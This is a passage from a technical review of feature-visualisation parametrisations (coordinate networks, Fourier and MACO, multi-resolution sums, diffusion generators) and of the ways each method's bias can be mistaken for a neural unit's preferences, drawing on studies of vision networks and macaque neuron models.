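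Ding and colleagues then tested the bipartite description by building new images from a fixed part of the MEI and random crops of an optimised texture. These images produced 86 per cent of the response to the original varied images. Images in which the texture filled the entire receptive field produced only 31 per cent. The fixed part is therefore necessary, at least for the highly invariant neurons they focused on.

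The team found which part of the image varied without using a latent variable, by measuring which pixels varied most across the 20 separate images. They then formed a hypothesis about that part without choosing a line, loop or torus in advance. A coordinate network adds a continuous path between the images, which is useful for drawing new ones and for aligning neurons.

### Searching without a response model

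All of these methods need gradients, so for a living neuron they depend on a model of its responses. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (Tausani, Muratore and colleagues, 2025) avoids this with Stretch-and-Squeeze, which uses only measured responses. An evolutionary algorithm produces new codes for a learned image generator and uses the responses to the resulting pictures to select the most promising codes.

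The search for invariant images starts from random codes and compares each picture with a reference image, usually the MEI. It tries to maximize ("stretch") the difference between the two images at a chosen stage of processing while minimizing ("squeezing") the change in the unit's activation. It looks for images that can't be improved on one goal without doing worse on the other, rather than combining both goals into a single score.

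For 77 class outputs of a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial examples, the resulting images differed more from the MEI than two typical ImageNet photographs differ from each other. On average, they produced 66 per cent of the MEI's activation, a much looser standard of invariance than the 85 or 90 per cent in the V1 studies.

The kind of variation depended on where the method measured difference. Measuring it in pixels led mainly to changes in brightness and contrast. Measuring it in a middle layer of the network led to changes in texture and colour, and measuring it in a deep layer led to changes in viewpoint or the number of objects. The same unit tolerates all these changes, so a family that varies only in phase or brightness doesn't show that the unit lacks other invariances. The distance measure may have favoured those changes. The same caution applies to Baroni's and Bashiri's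 contrastive terms, which compare pixels.

Even for an ordinary, non-robust classifier, the images from Stretch-and-Squeeze lacked the usual high-frequency patterns, which Tausani and colleagues take as a sign that the generator steers the search strongly towards natural images. The method thus avoids the response model's errors but introduces the generator's biases. The team found similar invariances when they simulated recording from a small fraction of a layer's units, but they have not yet tested the method on living neurons.

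### The direction of steepest decline

*Identifying sharpest tuning directions in visual sensory neurons* (2025), a diploma thesis from Charles University in Prague, adapts the coordinate-network method to find the image changes a neuron is most sensitive to, rather than those that barely affect its response. The network learns a series of images that starts at the MEI and follows the direction in which the response falls fastest. A contrastive term and a distance-based penalty keep the changes smooth and preserve the main structure of the stimulus.

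The thesis applies this to a response model of macaque V1. Fourier analysis of the image series showed systematic patterns in orientation and spatial frequency across the neurons. Some of these patterns may come from the coordinate network's bias towards certain frequencies. Comparing the series with steepest directions computed from pixels would show how much of the patterns remains without the network.

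## Fourier, multi-resolution and learned-generator alternatives

The main alternatives to a coordinate network differ in how much they rely on photographs. Fourier and multi-resolution parametrisations need little or no training data. A generator trained on photographs produces the most realistic images, but it also makes it hardest to tell which features come from the unit being visualized.

### Scaled waves

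In the Fourier parametrisation of *Feature Visualization*, the parameters z hold the strength and position of every wave. Fixed weights w make the coarse waves stronger, and the inverse Fourier transform F⁻¹ adds all the waves up:

x = F⁻¹(w · z)

Photographs have far more energy at low frequencies than at high ones. The Fourier parametrisation weights each frequency to compensate, so a typical photograph needs parameters of about the same size at every frequency. It also uses statistics from the training photographs to remove the correlation between the red, green and blue channels.

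Suppose a wave with f cycles across the image has weight 1/f. In plain gradient ascent, this weight scales the update twice, once when the gradient passes back to z and again when the image is recomputed from z. If both waves receive equal gradients, a wave of 50 cycles grows 2,500 times more slowly than a wave of one cycle. With Adam, which moves all parameters by similar amounts, it grows only about 50 times more slowly. Fine waves can still develop in both cases, but they take more steps.

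Opposite edges of the picture also match up, because each wave completes a whole number of cycles across the canvas. A shape that leaves the picture on one side and re-enters on the other may come from the waves, unless the program crops the borders.

The delay is often not enough on deep networks. In *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (2023), Fel, Boissin and colleagues made ten visualizations for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes with a vision transformer and averaged their spectra. The images had much more energy in fine waves than photographs do. The problem did not appear in the older networks LeNet and VGG, and adding more random shifts and rotations did not fix it in newer ones. Fel and colleagues suggest that the extra weight on coarse waves stops working when a network is too deep, though they don't test this explanation.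 Their explanation fits the calculation above, because a delay can't hold back fine waves if the gradient pushes them in the same direction throughout the search. Leaving out the finest waves, as Bladon and Bent did, solves the problem but removes all fine detail.

### Fixing the strength of every wave

Fel and colleagues' own method, Magnitude Constrained Optimization (MACO), fixes the strengths of the waves and lets the search change only their positions:

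x = F⁻¹(r e^(iφ))

Here r is the average magnitude (strength) of each wave in ImageNet photographs, and φ is the wave's phase (position). The choice is based on psychophysics experiments suggesting that people recognise objects mainly by phase.

The two-pixel image has only two waves, the sum x₁ + x₂ and the difference x₁ − x₂, and the phase of each is a plus or minus sign. If the magnitudes are fixed at their typical values, say 1 and 0.2, only four images are possible: (0.6, 0.4), (0.4, 0.6) and their negatives. For a unit that responds only to pixel 1, the search returns (0.6, 0.4), and further steps won't darken pixel 2.

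Larger images leave much more freedom, but MACO still can't produce a plain grating. Even if a unit responds best to ten stripes across the image, the image must also contain every other wave at its usual strength. The search can only arrange these waves so that they disturb the unit's response as little as possible. MACO also fixes the total contrast, as Baroni and colleagues' coordinate networks do.

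Fel and colleagues compared three parametrisations on 500 class outputs from each of three networks. FlexiViT and ViT are vision transformers, and ResNetV2 is a deep convolutional network. One measure was how far each picture's internal features lay from those of photographs of the same class. Another was the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), a standard measure of how much two collections of images differ. Lower is better for both:

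| Measure and network | MACO | Scaled Fourier | Pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from class photographs, FlexiViT | 1,473 | 1,815 | 1,866 |
| Distance from class photographs, ViT | 1,097 | 1,817 | 1,920 |
| Distance from class photographs, ResNetV2 | 1,248 | 1,837 | 1,933 |
| FID, FlexiViT | 231 | 250 | 247 |
| FID, ViT | 242 | 258 | 269 |
| FID, ResNetV2 | 313 | 318 | 346 |

They also tested the images on six other classifiers, which recognised the intended class in 48 to 97 per cent of the MACO images and 20 to 64 per cent of the Fourier images. MACO did better in all 18 comparisons.

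Besides their parametrisations, the methods differed in how they transformed the images. MACO used random noise and crops that covered a quarter of the image on average, while the other two methods used ten transformations from Lucid. In a separate test on FlexiViT without any of these transformations, the FID was 325 for MACO and 313 for the Fourier method. With them, it was about 210 for MACO and 259 for the Fourier method. MACO's advantage on this measure therefore depends on combining fixed magnitudes with the crops and noise. Images that resemble photographs also score better on the measures used, and MACO takes its magnitudes from photographs.

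The human study is more useful, because it tested whether the pictures help people predict a network's behaviour. Participants saw two copies of a photograph, each with a different part covered, and chose the one they thought would activate a given class output more. The analysis included 174 people, who each judged 57 pairs. Some saw MACO images, either plain or with a mask that made less important regions transparent. Others saw Fourier images or no visualization.

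The odds of a correct answer were about 1.9 times as high with plain MACO images as with Fourier images, and about 1.5 times as high with masked MACO images. Fourier images gave no significant advantage over seeing no visualization. But every unit was a class output, such as "peacock" or "broccoli". A participant who recognises broccoli in a visualization can choose the photograph in which the broccoli is still visible without learning how the network detects it. The result may not carry over to internal units without familiar names.

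### Starting from a photograph

MACO looked less suitable when the search started from a photograph. *Feature Accentuation* (2024) exaggerates the parts of a given image that excite a unit. It maximizes the unit's activation minus a penalty for moving away from the original photograph. The penalty compares the two images' activations in one of the network's layers, preferably an early one.

*Feature Accentuation* compared pixel, scaled Fourier and MACO parametrisations on InceptionV1 (also called GoogLeNet). The pixel parametrisation produced adversarial noise. The other two produced meaningful changes, but the MACO images were slightly noisier and had less contrast. The paper describes MACO as over-constrained in this setting and uses the scaled Fourier parametrisation for its remaining experiments.

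A likely reason is that MACO took its magnitudes from the starting photograph instead of the ImageNet average. Adding fur to a smooth animal normally strengthens the high-frequency components, but MACO keeps their magnitudes fixed, so the search has to move fine detail from elsewhere in the picture. However, the comparison was made by eye on one fairly old network, and *Feature Accentuation* still describes MACO as suitable for deeper networks.

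### Adding up resolutions

Fort and Whitaker (2025), in *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, build the image as a sum of smaller images, from a single colour to a full 224 × 224 grid:

x = ½ + ½ tanh(Σ resize(Pᵣ))

Each Pᵣ is an r × r colour image, enlarged to full size before the addition. The search adjusts all of them at once. The full-size component can produce any picture by itself, so the smaller ones bias the result without restricting which pictures are possible.

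With two pixels, this means one shared parameter and two separate ones, as in the two searches that shared a parameter. The pixels' common brightness therefore changes three times as fast as the difference between them. In a large image, the bias toward coarse patterns is much stronger. If the program enlarges each component in plain blocks, the single-colour component alone makes overall brightness change about 50,000 times (224²) faster.

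Fort and Whitaker used CLIP, a family of models that represent images and texts in the same space, to optimise images to match phrases such as "a photo of a volcanic eruption in Iceland". Optimising pixels alone produced noise. Adding random disturbances and using three CLIP models at once gave some structure. Representing the image as a sum of resolutions as well gave a coherent scene. They show this with example images but do not measure it. They also used extra prompts to discourage written words and encourage a certain style of rendering, so some of the images' appearance comes from those prompts.

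The power at spatial frequency f in the generated images fell roughly as 1/f², as it does in natural photographs. Fort and Whitaker take this as a sign that the method steers the search towards natural-looking solutions. A rough calculation suggests that the parametrisation could produce this falloff almost by itself.

In an n × n image, the r × r component speeds up every pattern it can represent by a factor of about (n/r)². It can represent a wave of f cycles only if r is at least 2f. Adding these factors for all resolutions from 2f to n gives about n²/(2f) when f is much smaller than n. If the gradient is equally strong at all frequencies, the amplitude of each wave falls roughly as 1/f and its power as 1/f². This assumes that every resolution is used and ignores the tanh. Fort and Whitaker used plain gradient steps rather than Adam, which would have weakened the effect. A power-spectrum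 slope near −2 would then appear even if the model had learned nothing about natural images.

The method has not been shown to work equally well for a single channel or neuron. Some CLIP models also gave particularly poor images for no obvious reason.

### From image codes to prompts

In 2016, Anh Nguyen and colleagues optimised the input code c of a trained generator G, rather than optimising the image x = G(c) directly. Because the code has 4,096 numbers, the image can change in at most 4,096 independent directions at any point in the search. That is less than 3 per cent of the 150,528 directions in which a 224 × 224 colour image could otherwise change, and it excludes most kinds of noise.

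A generator also affects which objective works. *Feature Visualization* describes class probabilities as a sound objective under a strong generative prior, although they work less well without one. Combining the prior with the class probability produces images that are both realistic and likely to belong to the class. If the classifier is accurate, these images will look much like ordinary photographs of the class and show little that is specific to that classifier.

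Newer methods use diffusion models, which turn random noise into a picture over many small steps. DiffExplainer optimises the numerical representation of a text prompt for such a model. *DEXTER* (Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues, 2025) searches for actual words, so a person can read the prompt as well as see the picture.

The search starts with a sentence that has gaps. A language model, BERT, fills the gaps, and the image generator Stable Diffusion draws the resulting sentence. The classifier then evaluates the image, and its gradient passes back through the whole chain to a small set of numbers that influence BERT's choice of words. Only these numbers change during the search. Stable Diffusion's text encoder has a different vocabulary from BERT, so only words that appear in both are useful.

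The gradient reaching these numbers was often too small for the search to make progress. Carnemolla and colleagues therefore record the unit's average response to each word tried in each gap, and also train the numbers to predict the best word so far. This gives a stronger signal, but it could keep the search close to words that happened to do well early on.

In one study, 100 participants compared the pictures with heatmaps of a classifier's attention. They favoured DEXTER for similarity in meaning and context, and DiffExplainer for similarity in shape, texture and colour. This fits DEXTER's use of words, which describe objects and scenes better than exact textures.

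Carnemolla and colleagues call the method data-free because it doesn't need the classifier's training photographs. But BERT and Stable Diffusion were trained on very large datasets, and what they learned affects the result.

VITAL (Gorgun and colleagues, 2025) changes the objective rather than the generator. It excites the unit while also matching the distribution of internal features to a reference distribution. When the reference comes from photographs, the choice of photographs contributes to the method's bias.

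### A prior written by hand or learned from photographs

Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that hand-made penalties bring a hidden prior into the picture. An image that maximises a(x) − λR(x) also maximises

exp(a(x)) · exp(−λR(x))

and the second factor acts like a probability assigned to each image before the unit has any say. If R is total variation, flat images are the most probable. An unusually smooth picture may then reflect the penalty more than the unit.

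They also object to looking only for the single best image, because the most probable image can be unlike nearly everything the distribution produces. For example, the most probable image under random noise is completely flat, yet no one who generates noise will ever see a flat image.

Zhou and colleagues therefore look for a whole distribution of images. It must reach a chosen average activation while staying as close as possible to the distribution of natural images, p(x). They measure closeness with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, and the solution is

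q(x) = p(x) exp(βa(x)) / Z

where β sets how strongly the activation counts and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose 90 per cent of natural images have activation 0 and the other 10 per cent have activation 1. To reach an average of 0.5, the formula makes the exciting images nine times as likely relative to the rest, so that both kinds are equally common. An unnatural pattern might have activation 3, but if its natural probability is 0, it never appears at any β.

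In practice, the method uses a diffusion model trained on ImageNet in place of p. At each step, the program predicts the finished image and nudges it toward higher activation. Zhou and colleagues call this sampler EnergyDPS. They tested it on features of the vision model DINOv3, with all methods tuned to similar activations.

Four people rated how clearly each set of images showed a common concept, on a scale from 1 to 4. For 100 random features, all four gave EnergyDPS a higher average than the method labelled MACO, but the difference was only 0.13 for one rater and 2.55 for another. The comparison is weak evidence about Fel and colleagues' parametrisation, because Zhou and colleagues describe their MACO baseline as optimising pixels directly. DEXTER did badly on the one feature they show, reaching an activation of 1.4 while the other methods reached about 15. They attribute this to the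 difficulty of putting some features into words.

Sampling images at different activation levels can also reveal what a single maximally activating image would miss. One feature gave green, court-like surfaces with line markings at low activation and a tennis ball at high activation, so a search for the maximum would show mainly the ball.

The argument against hand-made penalties is sound, but a diffusion model is also a prior from outside the network. Zhou and colleagues accept this and say that an explanation depends on the prior chosen. A total-variation penalty has the advantage that anyone can predict its effect on the image from the formula. A diffusion model's biases are spread over millions of weights, so a researcher can discover them only by experiment.

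### Realistic pictures and faithful ones

Making a picture more realistic can make it a worse example of what excites a unit. In Fel and colleagues' tests on FlexiViT, adding crops and noise to MACO made the images more like photographs, improving the FID from 325 to 208, but lowered the class score from 11.7 to about 5.

The more basic difficulty is that a generator, like other parametrisations, fills in the parts of the picture that don't affect the unit. Because these parts look realistic, viewers can easily mistake them for something the unit responds to.

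Zhou and colleagues guided their sampler with a DINOv3 feature and a text prompt at the same time. Across four sample images, the feature's activation stayed between 16.1 and 17.7, while the text-match score rose from 4 to 41 and the content changed markedly. The feature's activation therefore could not have determined most of what the images showed.

Automatic measures of image quality don't detect this. When Zhou and colleagues replaced the ImageNet diffusion model with one trained only on faces, the QualiCLIP score fell from 0.58 to 0.48 and the NRQM score hardly changed, from 6.78 to 6.74. Both scores were still higher than the baseline labelled MACO (0.42 and 4.49), even though most of the 100 random features presumably had nothing to do with faces.

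*Feature Accentuation* gives an example that starts from a real photograph of an iguana. Exaggerating the "school bus" output added details of a school bus to the picture, although this was one of the outputs that the iguana suppressed most. Someone who saw only the result might think the network had found something bus-like in the iguana.

Images that stay close to photographs are still a better guide to how the network processes photographs. *Feature Accentuation* also compared activations throughout the network, and those from ordinary visualizations of a class correlated poorly with those from real photographs. Activations from the exaggerated photographs correlated with those from real photographs of the class even better than the real photographs' activations did with one another. However, images close to photographs are a worse guide to whatever else excites the unit, and Fel and colleagues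 point out that showing a spurious feature may require an image with an unnatural spectrum.

### Choosing a parametrisation

Neither Fel and colleagues' benchmark nor Zhou and colleagues' includes coordinate networks, so a comparison has to rely mostly on how the methods work.

Pixels, a full Fourier basis and a sum of images at several resolutions can all draw the finest patterns the pixel grid allows. MACO can also draw fine patterns, but it can't change the amplitude of each frequency. The finest detail a coordinate network can draw depends on its input frequencies and activation functions. Learned generators produce sharp detail, but that detail may come from their training photographs.

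A coordinate network is usually the weakest choice for realism, because nothing in it is derived from photographs. Its strength is global coherence. Distant parts of the canvas depend on the same hidden edges and bands, which favours large connected shapes. Fourier parametrisations treat every position alike, so the same motif can easily appear in several places. Learned generators are also coherent, but because they have learned how whole objects and scenes are usually arranged.

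The methods also differ in how much they rely on data. A coordinate network and a sum of resolutions use none, scaled waves use colour correlations, and MACO uses the average ImageNet spectrum. A generator may draw on almost anything in its training data, including whole objects, so its influence is much harder to separate out.

Zhou and colleagues measured time and memory per image on one H100 graphics processor. Their MACO baseline took 48 seconds and 7.8 gigabytes, EnergyDPS 96 seconds and 14.6 gigabytes, and DiffExplainer 217 seconds and 26.5 gigabytes. The number of optimisation steps is a poor guide to the computation required. Fort and Whitaker used only 100 steps, but each step ran 32 disturbed copies through three CLIP models, for a total of 9,600 image evaluations. Lucid's coordinate network needs one evaluation at each of its 512 steps, plus memory for its hidden layers.

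A coordinate network is most useful for producing a continuous family of images or for shifting and rotating an image smoothly, as in the studies of visual cortex. For a single image of an ordinary channel, scaled waves are a simpler first choice, and a second parametrisation with a different bias is a useful check. The table lists starting points for other questions.

| Research question | Parametrisation | Bias accepted |
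|---|---|---|
| Does the unit respond to very fine or unnatural patterns? | Pixels, with little or no smoothing | Noise from the gradient may hide everything else |
| What pattern excites a channel in a network such as VGG or GoogLeNet? | Scaled waves with random shifts | Coarse patterns develop first; opposite borders join |
| What does a class output of a deep network respond to? | MACO | Every picture has the average spectrum of ImageNet |
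| What in this photograph could excite the unit more? | Scaled waves, starting from the photograph | The result stays close to the photograph but may add features it lacked |
| What image matches a CLIP description? | Sum of resolutions | Coarse patterns dominate, with a natural-looking spectrum |
| Which changes does a neuron tolerate, and do other neurons tolerate them too? | Coordinate network with a latent variable | Smooth, connected patterns; the researcher chooses the shape of the latent space |
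| Which objects or scenes that people can name raise a class score? | Diffusion model with a searched prompt | Only what the available words describe and the model can draw |
| Which natural-looking images excite a feature at different strengths? | Diffusion model guided by the activation | Images rare or absent in the training collection hardly appear |

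## Mistaking the parametrisation's structure for the unit's

Every parametrisation encourages some wrong conclusions about a unit. Researchers have found several of these errors in experiments, while others are risks that follow from how the parametrisations work. The best-documented case comes from work that predates Lucid's coordinate networks and mostly used evolutionary search instead of gradients.

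### Two encodings, one classifier

In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) evolved images that a classifier would assign to a chosen class with high probability. They hoped for recognisable pictures, but most of the results were unrecognisable, and they called these fooling images.

They represented the images in two ways. In the direct encoding, every pixel had its own colour values, which started as random noise and mutated independently. The indirect encoding was a CPPN with sine, Gaussian, sigmoid and linear nodes. It began without hidden nodes and gained them over the generations. With both encodings, the algorithm kept the best image so far for each class. It mutated one of these images at a time, and the new image replaced the current best for every class on which it scored higher.

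The first classifier was LeNet, a small network that recognises handwritten digits. Both encodings reached a median confidence of 99.99 per cent within 200 generations. The directly encoded images looked like television static, while the CPPN images had strokes and other regular shapes. On AlexNet, which sorts photographs into the 1,000 ImageNet classes, the encodings seemed to perform very differently. Directly encoded images had a median confidence of 21.59 per cent after 20,000 generations, and CPPN images had 88.11 per cent after only 5,000. The *Supplementary Material for Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (2015) gives a median of 86.7 per cent for real photographs that AlexNet classified correctly.

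The same paper contains evidence that AlexNet can also respond strongly to irregular patterns. Gradient ascent on the pixels gave mostly unrecognisable images with 99.99 per cent confidence, so the direct encoding could represent images that strongly excite the network, but evolution had failed to find them.

Gupta, Adami and Dolson (2025), in *SPOOF*, repeated the experiment and then gave both encodings the same, much larger budget. The original runs used 2,000 classifier evaluations per class for CPPN images and 8,000 for directly encoded ones. The longer runs used 50,000 for each. The table gives the median confidence in per cent:

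| Classifier | CPPN, original budget | Direct, original budget | CPPN, 50,000 evaluations | Direct, 50,000 evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 90.81 | 25.89 | 99.15 | 99.91 |
| ResNet-50 | 51.62 | 28.67 | 81.82 | 79.51 |
| ViT-B/16 | 79.48 | 95.08 | 92.41 | 99.49 |

With equal budgets, the gap on AlexNet disappears, and on ResNet-50 it shrinks to about two points. On the vision transformer ViT-B/16, directly encoded images did better with both budgets, though in the original runs they also had four times as many evaluations. Regular patterns are therefore unnecessary for high confidence. On AlexNet, the CPPN mainly gave evolution a head start, probably because one mutation can change a whole pattern, while the direct encoding has to build an image from independent changes to single pixels. (The head start is in evaluations, not hours. The long CPPN runs on AlexNet took 74 hours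 and the direct ones 2.)

### Symmetry and repetition read as selectivity

Many of the CPPN images repeat a motif, such as the grid of buttons in an image for "remote control". A sine node produces repeats and a Gaussian node produces mirror images whatever the class, so the repetition does not by itself show that the class output is selective for it. Because the networks grow as they evolve, evolution also produces simple, regular images before complicated ones. Once the confidence is close to 100 per cent, surplus copies that do not lower it can remain.

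Nguyen and colleagues tested whether the copies mattered by removing some of them by hand and showing AlexNet the edited images. In many cases its confidence fell, but only slightly. So the extra copies contributed, but much less than their prominence in the pictures suggests. But a small fall in confidence can correspond to a large fall in the log-odds, which measure the class's lead over all its rivals together. If confidence falls from 99.99 to 99 per cent, for example, the log-odds halve, from 9.2 to 4.6. Raw class scores would have made the test more informative.

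Nguyen and colleagues concluded more broadly that such networks tend to learn local features rather than the global structure of objects. They argued that a network that had learned the structure should give lower confidence to an image with many pairs of fox ears. They also pointed to earlier pictures, made by gradient ascent on pixels without any sine nodes, in which features such as a fox's ears repeat.

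In their 2019 survey, however, Nguyen and colleagues suggest that when a search changes pixels separately, adding one more local feature is easier than arranging a whole object. Pieces of bell pepper scattered across a picture may therefore come from the search, and don't show that the network has learned only the pieces. The objective can also encourage repetition. A channel's activation adds up its neurons' responses at all positions, so copies of a motif raise it even if each neuron responds to a single motif.

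Comparing classes within one encoding gives better evidence about the classifier. Over many runs on LeNet, CPPN images for the digit 1 tended to have vertical bars, and those for 2 a horizontal bar in the lower half. The node types and the search were the same for every digit, so the difference must come from LeNet. Many images also carried over to other networks. Two networks with the same architecture but different random starts each gave the intended top label to about 64 per cent of the images evolved for the other. The figure was 17 to 21 per cent between AlexNet and GoogLeNet, compared with 0.1 per cent for guessing. The images thus contain features that several networks associate with the class, but the encoding strongly influences how often those features appear and how they are arranged.

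The removal test is direct evidence that a picture can show more repetition than the classifier needs, but the risk of a similar error with symmetry is only inferred.

A parametrisation built from waves can mislead in a similar way. For the parahippocampal place area, a brain region that responds to scenes and buildings, Bladon and Bent obtained fields of straight, parallel lines in all five restarts. A single wave in their Fourier parametrisation is a field of parallel stripes, so this pattern is among the easiest for it to produce. The same settings produced different images for the other regions, so the model of this region must have contributed to the lines too. Bladon and Bent sensibly describe the lines without calling them architecture.

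### Smooth shapes read as a preference for coarse features

Broad, soft shapes suggest that a unit prefers coarse features, but many coordinate networks and Fourier parametrisations draw such shapes first for any unit. The LeNet images show how unreliable the inference is. Anyone who saw only the CPPN images would think that LeNet needed strokes to recognise a digit, yet it gave static the same 99.99 per cent. (At such high values, the probability doesn't reveal which kind of image has the higher raw score.)

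Bladon and Bent's grid of waves also limits the detail in their pictures. The finest wave has 8 pixels per cycle, although the sigmoid that follows can sharpen its edges. The small oriented edges in their images for V1 can't be much finer than this, even if the model would respond to finer ones.

Bladon and Bent's main images were grey, but they also tried the same grid with colour. The colour image for the face area had a pink and teal tint and a finer texture over the face. Its predicted response was 0.343, compared with 0.339 for the grey image. Bladon and Bent regard the texture as adversarial and the grey image as the more faithful measure of the response to faces. The grey image is easier to read, but with scores this close, there is no sign that the model responds more strongly to a smooth face than to a textured one.

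Attributing a preference for coarse features to a unit on the basis of such pictures is a reasoned risk.

### A coherent scene read as object detection

A picture of a recognisable object suggests that the unit detects that object. Some of the CPPN images resembled their class, including those for a chain-link fence, a computer keyboard and a bagel. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) showed 48 CPPN images to 200 people, who chose between AlexNet's label and the label of another image. They agreed with AlexNet 74 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing, and 98 per cent of participants did better than chance.

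In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) reanalysed these experiments and found much weaker agreement. When people could choose from all 48 labels, they picked AlexNet's label for only about 10 per cent of the images, against 2 per cent by chance. For 21 of the 48 images, agreement was at or below chance. Zhou and Firestone had reported that almost 90 per cent of people agreed with AlexNet in this task, but they counted anyone who matched it on at least two of the 48 images as agreeing.

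Dujmović and colleagues then chose ten images and gave people alternatives that shared an obvious visual feature with each one. For example, AlexNet had classified an image with a fluorescent orange curve as a volcano, so the other choices were a lighter, a missile and a table lamp. People chose AlexNet's label 28.5 per cent of the time, barely above the 25 per cent expected from guessing, compared with 49.8 per cent when the alternatives were random. They could use the orange curve to rule out unrelated labels, but not to identify a volcano. So a picture that looks right once the viewer knows the class is weak evidence that the unit detects the whole object.

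The encoding may also affect which images resemble their class. Fences and keyboards consist of repeated elements, which sine nodes produce easily, so a good likeness may partly reflect how well the class suits a CPPN. Regularity isn't essential, though. When Zhou and Firestone asked people to match eight images of static to class labels, average agreement was 29 per cent, against 12.5 per cent by chance.

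Learned generators increase the risk because they can draw whole scenes. In their survey, Nguyen and colleagues describe a unit that detects television screens in a network trained to classify scenes. The generated images suggested that the unit also detects people on television. That may be true, but a generator trained on photographs can also put a person on a screen because the two often occur together, and we can't tell from the image which explanation is right.

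The captioning network that still reported a bird after the bird was removed demonstrates that a description can name an object the network didn't need. The survey also reports a useful test for the opposite error, which is to take a visualization's incoherence as evidence of what the network doesn't use. Videos optimised for an activity-recognition network looked like unrelated frames. Changing each frame separately during the search could produce this by itself, but shuffling the frames of real videos also left the network's top labels much the same. The shuffling result makes it reasonable to conclude that the network made little use of frame order.

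### A common style read as similarity between units

When the pictures of two units look alike, the units may respond to similar things, or the pictures may just share the style of their parametrisation. An experiment by Nguyen and colleagues shows how recognisable such a style can be. They trained a new AlexNet with an extra class for fooling images, then tested it on 70 CPPN images from Picbreeder. The network classified 45 of them as fooling images, although nobody had made them to excite a classifier. It may have learned the style of CPPNs, or only how CPPN images differ from photographs.

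New CPPN images evolved against this network reached a median confidence of 11.7 per cent, down from 88.1. When Gupta and colleagues retrained only the last layer of AlexNet, new CPPN images still reached 84 per cent, compared with about 91 before. The drop may have been smaller because recognising the style requires features that the earlier layers don't develop when trained on photographs alone.

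The search can also make images resemble one another. In Nguyen and colleagues' experiment, an image evolved for one class could become the starting point for another. Within one run, the images for three kinds of lizard looked alike, and so did those for three small dogs. In a second run, the images for the same classes again looked alike, but in a different way. Closely related images excited all three lizard outputs, so the outputs do have something in common, but the particular look the images shared depended on the run.

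Units' responses to each other's images are better evidence that the units are similar than how the images look. Bladon and Bent's images for V1 and V2, the second visual area, were sometimes impossible to tell apart, which the shared parametrisation could partly explain. They also measured the predicted response of each area to the other's images. The V2 image produced a predicted response of 0.158 in V1, about the same as the 0.155 from V1's own image. This supports the view that the model treats the two areas alike, at least for these images.

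Readers could wrongly infer that units are similar because their visualizations share a style, but this risk is itself an inference. The Picbreeder test shows that images made for different purposes can share recognisable features, but it doesn't include an example of someone making this mistake about units.

### Realism read as fidelity

A picture is not more faithful to the unit just because it looks natural. With the diffusion sampler, changing the text prompt changed the scenes but hardly changed the feature's activation.

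However, a learned generator doesn't necessarily hide what is unusual about a network. In their survey, Nguyen and colleagues report that their generator could also draw blurry, cut-up and wrongly coloured images. When they trained a classifier on photographs with swapped colour channels, the pictures generated for it showed the swapped colours, even though the generator had learned from normal photographs. This is good evidence that the generator can convey an unnatural colour preference, but not that it can convey every unnatural shape or texture.

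The problem is larger in *Letting the Neural Code Speak* (Lad, Franke and colleagues, 2026), a study of macaque neurons, because it combines several models trained on similar images. The study used response models of 438 neurons in V1 and 205 in V4, a later visual area. For each neuron, it searched 1.2 million ImageNet photographs for the 15 with the highest predicted response. The language model Gemini 3.0 Pro summarised what the captions of those photographs had in common. The image generator Imagen 4.0 drew new images from the summary, which were then rotated, scaled and shifted to raise the predicted response. For 96.1 per cent of V4 neurons, the response to the best generated image exceeded the 95th percentile of the neuron's responses to natural images.

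This success could be partly circular. Features that are common in ImageNet tend to be easy for Gemini to describe and for Imagen to draw, and the response models represent them well. Lad and colleagues warn that this agreement among the models may inflate the apparent success without reflecting the neurons. As a control, they applied the same spatial search to random ImageNet photographs, using the same response models. With these photographs, only 8.8 per cent of V4 neurons passed the 95th percentile. None passed the 99th, compared with 84.4 per cent for generated images.

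The control is convincing evidence against the claim that shared biases alone explain the result. But Imagen didn't produce the control images, so the control doesn't rule out that prompts describing one bold feature in detail might give images that excite many V4 neurons. A comparison with images generated for other neurons would test this.

The 96.1 per cent also counts each neuron's best image. By the definition of a percentile, the best of ten random photographs would exceed the 95th percentile for about 40 per cent of neurons, even without a spatial search. The control figure of 8.8 per cent therefore doesn't seem to involve a comparable selection of the best image. But selection probably can't explain most of the success, because the best of ten would exceed the 99th percentile for only about 10 per cent of neurons.

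Lad and colleagues acknowledge that the control can't show whether the descriptions hold for images unlike ImageNet. They also tested the images only on response models, not on the animals.

A method's failures can also be mistaken for properties of the unit. Descriptions of what suppresses a neuron worked for 97.6 per cent of the V4 neurons tested but only 56.6 per cent of those in V1, where random photographs worked for 23.5 per cent. Lad and colleagues point out that language may be too imprecise for exact orientations and stripe widths, or that Imagen may fail to draw them. The V1 failures therefore don't establish that many V1 neurons lack a describable suppressive pattern.

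### Choosing among restarts

All of these errors become more likely when researchers run a search several times and show only one result. Dujmović and colleagues measured the effect with the fooling images. Five evolutionary runs had produced five CPPN images for each class. For ten classes, they used a preliminary study to pick the images that represented the class best and worst, then showed the two sets to separate groups of 100 people. Participants chose from four labels, and their agreement with AlexNet was well above chance (25 per cent) for the best images and significantly below it for the worst. The classes, the classifier and the encoding were the same for both groups. A paper that printed only the best images would therefore make AlexNet look much more like human vision than one that printed only the worst.

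Bladon and Bent ran five restarts for each brain region. For the face area, the image with the highest predicted response wasn't clearly the most face-like, so they recommend choosing examples by inspection rather than by predicted response. This is reasonable because a search can raise the predicted response with texture that nobody can interpret. But inspection favours the image that best matches the researcher's expectations, and a researcher who knows the face area's function expects a face.

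The effect grows quickly with the number of runs. If each run has a 10 per cent chance of producing a convincing face by accident, the chance of getting at least one is 41 per cent with five runs and more than 99 per cent with 50. A reader who sees only the chosen image needs to know how many runs it was chosen from. Choosing by activation doesn't depend on what the researcher expects to see, but it can favour runs that exploit adversarial texture.

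Bladon and Bent's results depend less on inspection than their advice might suggest. They report the responses of the most activating restarts and display an image for each of the 35 searches. They say every restart for the face area contained facial features. Only four of the five images displayed for that area are unselected evidence for this, because the fifth is the hand-picked substitute. They also judged the likeness themselves and leave tests with other viewers to future work.

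## Testing whether a pattern belongs to the unit

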